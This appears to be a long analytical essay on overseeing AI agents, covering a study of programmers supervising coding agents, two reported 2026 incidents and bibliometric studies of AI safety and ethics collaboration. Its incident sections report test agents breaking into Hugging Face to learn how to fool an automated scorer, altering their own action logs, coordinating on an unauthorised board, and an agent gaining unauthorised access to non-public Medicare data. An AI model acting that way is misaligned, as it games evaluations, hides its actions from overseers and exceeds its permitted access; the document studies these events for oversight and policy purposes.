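The EU's AI Act requires people to keep meaningful control over high-risk AI, and human oversight is a core requirement in the European Commission's guidance on trustworthy AI. Three Microsoft researchers, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that such rules assume oversight is feasible. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 programmers who regularly used software agents at work about how they supervised the agents.

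Programmers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, then planned the work with it and divided the job into small tasks. Afterwards they reviewed the code. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never read its reasoning in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the small tasks explain this, since an agent may finish one before there is much to watch.

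How carefully programmers then reviewed the code varied a lot. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly what the code did. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Agents produce so much code that people struggle to understand it, and after each fix people feel they have to check everything again in case the agent changed something else. Many therefore took shortcuts, trusting the result if the agent's plan had looked sensible or accepting code because it passed its tests.

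This makes sense for a busy programmer but weakens oversight as a safeguard. An agent can write a good plan and then depart from it, and one interviewee estimated that agents explained their own behaviour wrongly, and with complete confidence, about a tenth of the time. The study covered only 17 programmers, 12 of them at Microsoft. However, the programmers were experienced users at well-resourced companies, so a clerk who supervises an invoicing agent will probably do worse. Some of the programmers also had little say over the agent, including one who used an agent that another team had set up and did not choose its model.

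### What the records showed about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the attack on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis written at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) compares the two reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

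OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked. The investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 that later joined the attack. They could follow how the attack grew because agents joined it gradually and often wrote down why.

METR and Redwood found from these records that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents already had a way to produce an answer to any task. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore not have removed their motive. Hugging Face's own records, which it had used for a report in July, could show what happened on its servers but would have revealed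 much less about the agents' reasons.

The evidence has limits. A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acts, as OpenAI's white paper had acknowledged in 2023. The agents put considerable work into altering the logs of their actions, and one of them often assigned that work to others. Investigators therefore need copies of the logs that the agents can't change. OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. Its own report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

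OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It has since admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely.

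METR called OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations, but it was voluntary. A request from Hugging Face could not have forced OpenAI to hand over the transcripts, and another company might refuse.

### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

In the Australian case, most of the delay came after the agent had finished. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The government released them in November after a senator requested them.

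| Event | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally, at the latest | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national security and AI safety officials have all heard | 19 September | 92 |
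| The government announces the breach | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI had a record of its agent's actions but found the incident only during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline would not have helped before then, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to report. It would have helped during the next 29 days, when the Australian government still did not know about the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained specifically about this delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

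The government was slow too. OpenAI wrote to a public address for reporting security problems, and staff at Services Australia did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The news took another week to reach all the national officials. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. An identifier on the agent's requests might have made its access easier to trace, but only if someone at the agency had been checking.

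OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, taken passwords or deleted anything. This finding is reassuring, but it came from the company whose agent was responsible, and Australia was still investigating when Albanese announced the breach.

Both cases involved agents that OpenAI was testing internally. Those agents would not have qualified for the AI Agent Index, and rules for released products would not have covered the Medicare access either. Staufer and colleagues warned in February that agents inside the leading companies were much harder to examine than those on the market.

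### Who responded, and with whom

METR and Redwood produced a joint report, but both belong to the AI safety side. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. Other researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan published a separate analysis in September.

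In July, Hugging Face published a technical report on a break-in. Although the company employs Margaret Mitchell and other ethics researchers, the report was not a response from ethics researchers or a joint statement with the safety organisations.

The METR and Redwood investigation focused mainly on what the agents did and why, which safety researchers need to know to prevent a repetition. Albanese and the Australian senator asked who had known about the breach, when they had told the people responsible for the portal, and why it took so long. These questions were closer to the concerns of AI ethics. Both kinds of inquiry require many of the same records, and one investigation could have answered both sets of questions.

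### What governments could collect, and what they have adopted

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, had argued that governments should take the lead in monitoring AI systems after release. Merlin Stein was at Oxford and Connor Dunlop at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The three researchers wanted governments to connect information about which industries use a model, what people do with it, and what harm results. For example, a regulator that learned that many companies screen job applicants with the same few systems could check whether complaints of discrimination come from applicants to those companies.

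Stein and colleagues suggested requesting data on the number of users, usage by industry and region, and how often applications use outside tools, which would roughly indicate how independently the applications can act. They also recommended that governments support agent identifiers and work with developers to study agents' behaviour, possibly through logs. Companies might object that usage figures would help their competitors, and users expect privacy. Stein and colleagues suggested asking people to donate their data, or analysing it in anonymous form.

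They proposed that governments consider requiring reports of major incidents and appointing an ombudsman to hear citizens' complaints. They cited examples from transport, where accident investigations have greatly reduced deaths, but only in rich countries, and from health care, where reports work best when they lead to standard corrective action. When OpenAI emailed a warning to Services Australia, no such procedure was in place and nobody was expecting the email.

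Some of this is already in European law. Stein and colleagues cite two articles of the EU's AI Act, one on monitoring systems after they reach the market and the other on serious incidents. Both cover high-risk systems on the market, so they are a poor fit for an agent that its developer is still testing.

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it and to keep people accountable for its actions. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for agents, including how to identify and authorise them. Chan, South and their colleagues had worked on the same problems, but the overlap alone doesn't show that officials followed their designs or consulted ethics or safety researchers.

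In response to the Medicare incident, the Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. According to Information Age, the breach strengthened the government's case for introducing a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. To cover a repeat of the June incident, that law would have to apply to agents that a company has not yet released, including those it runs in another country.

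## How much the two communities worked together

Researchers from AI ethics and AI safety mostly responded separately to the incidents of 2026. That might only reflect who was asked to investigate, so it is useful to compare how often they work together at other times, which two studies have measured across thousands of papers. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to rate how seriously each paper deals with the other field. Neither study covers agent governance separately.

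### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the big machine-learning meetings. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact", and kept the papers that matched at least one. Many of these were mainly about something else, so they used a language model to remove them. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

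A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list. A paper that matches three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. Papers that score exactly 1 are pure safety, those that score 0 are pure ethics, and the rest are mixed. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and fewer than 10% were mixed. Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers in the collection.

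Roytburg and Miller linked people who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, homophily, the share of links joining two researchers from the same community, was 83.1%. It would have been about 50% if they had chosen their co-authors without regard to field.

But 2,328 of those authors, or 51%, count as mixed, meaning they have written about both subjects. This seems odd when five out of six collaborations stay within one community.

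One reason is that researchers are easily classified as mixed. Someone with ten papers on jailbreaks and one on gender bias counts as mixed, as does a fairness researcher whose paper happens to match "validation", a term on the safety list. Such researchers may never have worked with anyone from the other field.

The other reason is how Roytburg and Miller calculated homophily. They don't explain how they treated the mixed authors here, but their percentages fit a count with only three kinds of link: safety to safety, ethics to ethics, and safety to ethics. So they must have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each to a side.

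Leaving out the mixed authors would remove every link between the communities and make homophily 100%. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, it would count towards both their scores, and at least one of them would no longer be pure. Each mixed author was probably assigned to the side he or she had written more about.

If so, the two figures are compatible. Half of the repeat authors have touched on both subjects, but they mostly write with people who lean the same way. In that case, though, the 83.1% can't establish Roytburg and Miller's claim that these collaborators are "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

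The scoring can also hide collaboration between the two communities. Suppose a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write three fairness papers together, and nothing else in the collection. Both are then labeled ethics researchers, and their partnership counts as evidence of the divide. Co-authors tend to get the same label when the labels come from papers they share. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and their joint papers, so it doesn't correct for this. It would be better to label each person by their training, or by the papers they wrote without the co-author in question. True homophily is probably lower than 83.1%, though nobody can say by how much.

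### Does the link depend on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors, or about 230 people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the connections between the communities to 5% of papers, but their results give that figure for authors.

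With the labels shuffled, the same 5% still carried 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everybody in a network like this, whatever their subject, so the concentration, though real, has little to do with safety and ethics.

The same applies to their evidence that the connection is fragile. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero, but it also fell to zero with shuffled labels. The abstract of Roytburg and Miller's July 2026 version no longer includes the claim that removing a few authors or papers would dramatically increase segregation, but still includes the figure of 5% of papers.

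Their test of how many people can reach one another is more useful. Within five steps, co-authorship connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, modestly below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. It connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

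Roytburg and Miller's study covers only part of the work on deployed agents. FAccT, where both papers on agents appeared, is one of its twelve conferences, but OpenAI's white paper and Google DeepMind's report on assistants did not appear at any of them. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they had not been peer-reviewed and many would later appear at a conference anyway. This is reasonable for machine learning in general, but it leaves out much of the work on agent governance.

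### What a language model made of 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints. Their ethics collection consists of all 1,775 FAccT and AIES papers since 2018. They gathered the 1,780 papers in their safety collection from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 laboratories, individual researchers and other sources. Both collections run to 9 July 2025.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read the papers, apart from 19 whose full text was not available online. It scored each from 1 to 4 for engagement and for integration, and a score of 3 or more counted as high. It classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged, meaning low on both. The other 163 fell into the three remaining modes:

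| Mode | Ethics collection | Safety collection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 the model had initially placed in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was not very good, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

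The checkers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The model may well have been right in those cases, but the higher figures are not an independent test of it, because the checkers had already seen its reasons.

The check on disengaged papers was also limited. Even if the model classified all 100 papers in the check correctly, it could plausibly have misclassified up to 3% of the rest, or about 100 papers, which is more than all the bridging papers it found. It seems safe to conclude that few papers deal seriously with the other field, but the counts of 72, 59 and 32 could easily change.

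The 59 papers that bridge the two fields usually discuss whose values an AI system should follow. None deals with robustness against attacks, a large subject in safety research. Public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety collection but in only one of the 21 from ethics. The low count in ethics is surprising because that field relies on audits and because the two fields' proposals for agents overlap most on oversight.

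### An ethics concern from safety researchers

Only six of the 163 papers deal with the collective safety of many AI systems, which covers problems such as collusion, shared failures and breakdowns in coordination. This is the theme closest to the governance of agents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show the two fields meeting on it by pairing a quotation from each. The safety concern comes from *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey led by Usman Anwar. The ethics concern, that agents built from the same components may share weaknesses, comes from *Visibility into AI Agents*.

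The second paper counts as ethics because it appeared at FAccT. But four of its twelve authors worked at GovAI, which is on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of sources for safety papers. Four of the twelve, Alan Chan, David Krueger, Lewis Hammond and Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote the survey that represents the safety side. In this example, the two fields are connected largely because the same people published in two places.

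The label also affects the scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model which collection each paper came from and asked how far the paper engaged with the other field. For *Visibility into AI Agents* the other field was safety, which is close to several of its authors' own work. Safety researchers who discuss safety problems at an ethics conference can therefore appear to be engaging with another field. With the opposite label, the paper might not have been among the six.

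Labels can also mislead in the other direction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use *Build Agent Advocates*, by Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, as an example of bridging. They cite it as a preprint, so it must have come from the safety collection, even though it is about corporate power and Lazar has written extensively on AI ethics. The 59 bridging papers are reasonable evidence that some researchers connect the two fields' problems, but much weaker evidence that people from different communities worked together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't claim that they did.

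### Who kept writing about agents

Neither study covers agent governance separately, so the best available check is to compare the author lists of papers on the subject, as the table does for eight of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, has the longest author list.

| Paper | Authors | Also wrote the 2023 FAccT paper | Also wrote the 2024 FAccT paper |
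|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (FAccT 2023) | 22 | – | 3: Chan, Krueger, Rajkumar |
| *Visibility into AI Agents* (FAccT 2024) | 12 | 3: Chan, Krueger, Rajkumar | – |
| *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) | 10 | 3: Chan, Krueger, Rajkumar | 7 |
| South and colleagues (2025) | 8 | 1: Chan | 1: Chan |
| Hammond and colleagues (2025) | 44 | 1: Chan | 3: Chan, Ezell, Hammond |
| Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) | 3 | 0 | 1: Kolt |
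| Mitchell and colleagues (2025) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bengio and colleagues (2025) | 13 | 0 | 0 |

This is a small, hand-picked sample. It includes the papers that matter most to this history, so it can show who stayed but not how common collaboration is in the field.

Nineteen of the 22 authors from 2023 did not return in 2024. Some moved to related work, including Yawen Duan, who worked on the AI Agent Index, and Tegan Maharaj and Lauro Langosco, who worked on the survey led by Anwar. A much larger share of the 2024 group kept working together, and more than half of its members also wrote *IDs for AI Systems*.

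Of the three authors who continued from 2023 to 2024, Krueger and Chan have safety backgrounds, although Chan is also interested in bridging the two fields. The third, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was at Cambridge both times, which doesn't place him in either community. Shalaleh Rismani, the 2023 author who was most clearly an ethics researcher, did not continue.

Much of the continuity depends on Chan. Without him, South and colleagues' paper would share no authors with either FAccT paper, and the multi-agent report would share none with the 2023 paper. Roytburg and Miller were right to worry about networks that rely on a few brokers, though their figures don't show that the safety–ethics link is unusually dependent on them.

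Researchers from outside technical safety joined later. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* had Lazar, a philosopher, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, among its senior authors. Lazar then wrote with Noam Kolt, a co-author of the 2024 FAccT paper. These collaborations brought in philosophers and legal scholars more than the fairness and labour researchers who are central to FAccT. Neither Mitchell's group nor Bengio's shares an author with any other paper in the table.

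### Joint institutions and projects

The multi-agent report is the largest joint project in the table. Hammond and his co-authors sort the dangers into conflict, collusion, and failures to coordinate. Its authors include Hadfield; Iason Gabriel, who led Google DeepMind's report on assistants; and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote about algorithmic fairness and structural injustice for AIES in 2022. Others come from safety organisations, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

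After Hammond's name, the report lists its authors in several alphabetical groups, which usually reflect different levels of contribution. Gabriel, Hadfield and Kasirzadeh are all in the last group. If that means these three mainly advised, safety researchers may again have done most of the framing, as in the 2023 FAccT paper, but the three still put their names to the report.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is more durable because it doesn't depend on a particular paper, and its annual conference gives people a reason to come back. The conference proceedings had reached a second volume by July 2026, when Roytburg and Miller's study appeared there. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the papers have authors from both communities, so it's unclear whether the two groups work together or simply submit to the same place.

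Roytburg and Miller suggest that such a conference could do more by running sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, and by having mixed panels review the results. They also propose shared tests in which a model would have to both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly. A similar test for agents, with a score that both safety and ethics researchers would have to accept, might measure whether an agent can refuse a hijacker's instructions without also refusing more of the legitimate requests written in imperfect English.

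Workshops and shared funding have produced less visible results. The 2025 workshop on law-following AI drew mainly on law and computer science, and OpenAI's announcements of its 2023 grants did not name the recipients. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some funding sources encourage confrontation over cooperation, and how to create neutral places to work together. They also suggest joint doctoral programmes, which would take years but train people who don't have to choose a side.

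### Four readings of the record

The case that agents produced a lasting collaboration rests on a few people who published together more than once. Chan and Hadfield co-wrote both *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and the multi-agent report. Chan, Hammond and Kasirzadeh co-wrote both that report and the 2024 survey of safety problems. Kasirzadeh has a clear publication record in ethics, so these are repeated partnerships across the divide. Few of them would appear in Roytburg and Miller's data, which excludes preprints and reports. New fields often begin with a handful of people who know each other, and three years is not long. But two people can appear on a paper with dozens of authors and hardly speak to each other, and there are far fewer examples from small teams, where collaboration is hard to avoid.

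In February 2025, Mitchell's group and Bengio's group argued against building certain agents in two separate papers, which supports the case for parallel agendas. A joint paper would have been harder for either community to dismiss. Disagreement about the dangers may not be the main obstacle to working together. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model record the positions taken in the 163 papers, only 1.4% of the positions rejected a risk or a remedy outright, and 71% endorsed one. If researchers who look at the other field mostly accept the concerns they discuss but still rarely write together, separate conferences, funders and careers are a more likely explanation. These figures depend on the model's reading of the papers, and they leave out the 95.4% who may have ignored the other field because they thought little of it.

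A more suspicious reading is that safety researchers adopted the venues and vocabulary of ethics. Chan and colleagues began their 2023 abstract with the achievements of FATE research and presented their work as a continuation of it. By 2024 the most prominent ethics researcher was no longer a co-author, but the venue was the same. Consistent with this reading, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that in the wider literature the language of safety papers has been moving closer to that of ethics papers, but ethics papers have not moved towards safety papers in the same way. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike, but that alone would not explain why the movement is mostly in one direction.

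A kinder explanation of the evidence is that researchers who submit to FAccT may learn something from having to satisfy its reviewers. The 2024 paper's example of a hiring agent that slowly entrenches bias is a real ethics problem, and it affects what the authors think logs should record. They also passed up a chance to sound like ethics researchers. *Visibility into AI Agents* explains that they chose the word "visibility", which they thought regulators used more, over "transparency", which is in FAccT's name. They seem to have been writing for officials at least as much as for the ethics community.

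Finally, the separation may be useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour work on bridging problems but give a good account of the case against merging the communities. Independent groups pursue different lines of inquiry, and a forced synthesis could dilute both. Some of the communities' disagreements are about values, which more evidence won't settle. Mitchell's group and Bengio's group would restrict different kinds of agent, and a joint committee might have compromised on a definition that missed one kind. Separation also makes it harder for a company to satisfy all its critics by funding one group.

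Working separately does more harm when safeguards interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language in models have made the models more biased against marginalised groups. They also warn that researchers in each field can waste time rediscovering what those in the other already know. With agents, one team can argue for complete logs and another for users' privacy, but the deployer still has to decide when to delete the logs.
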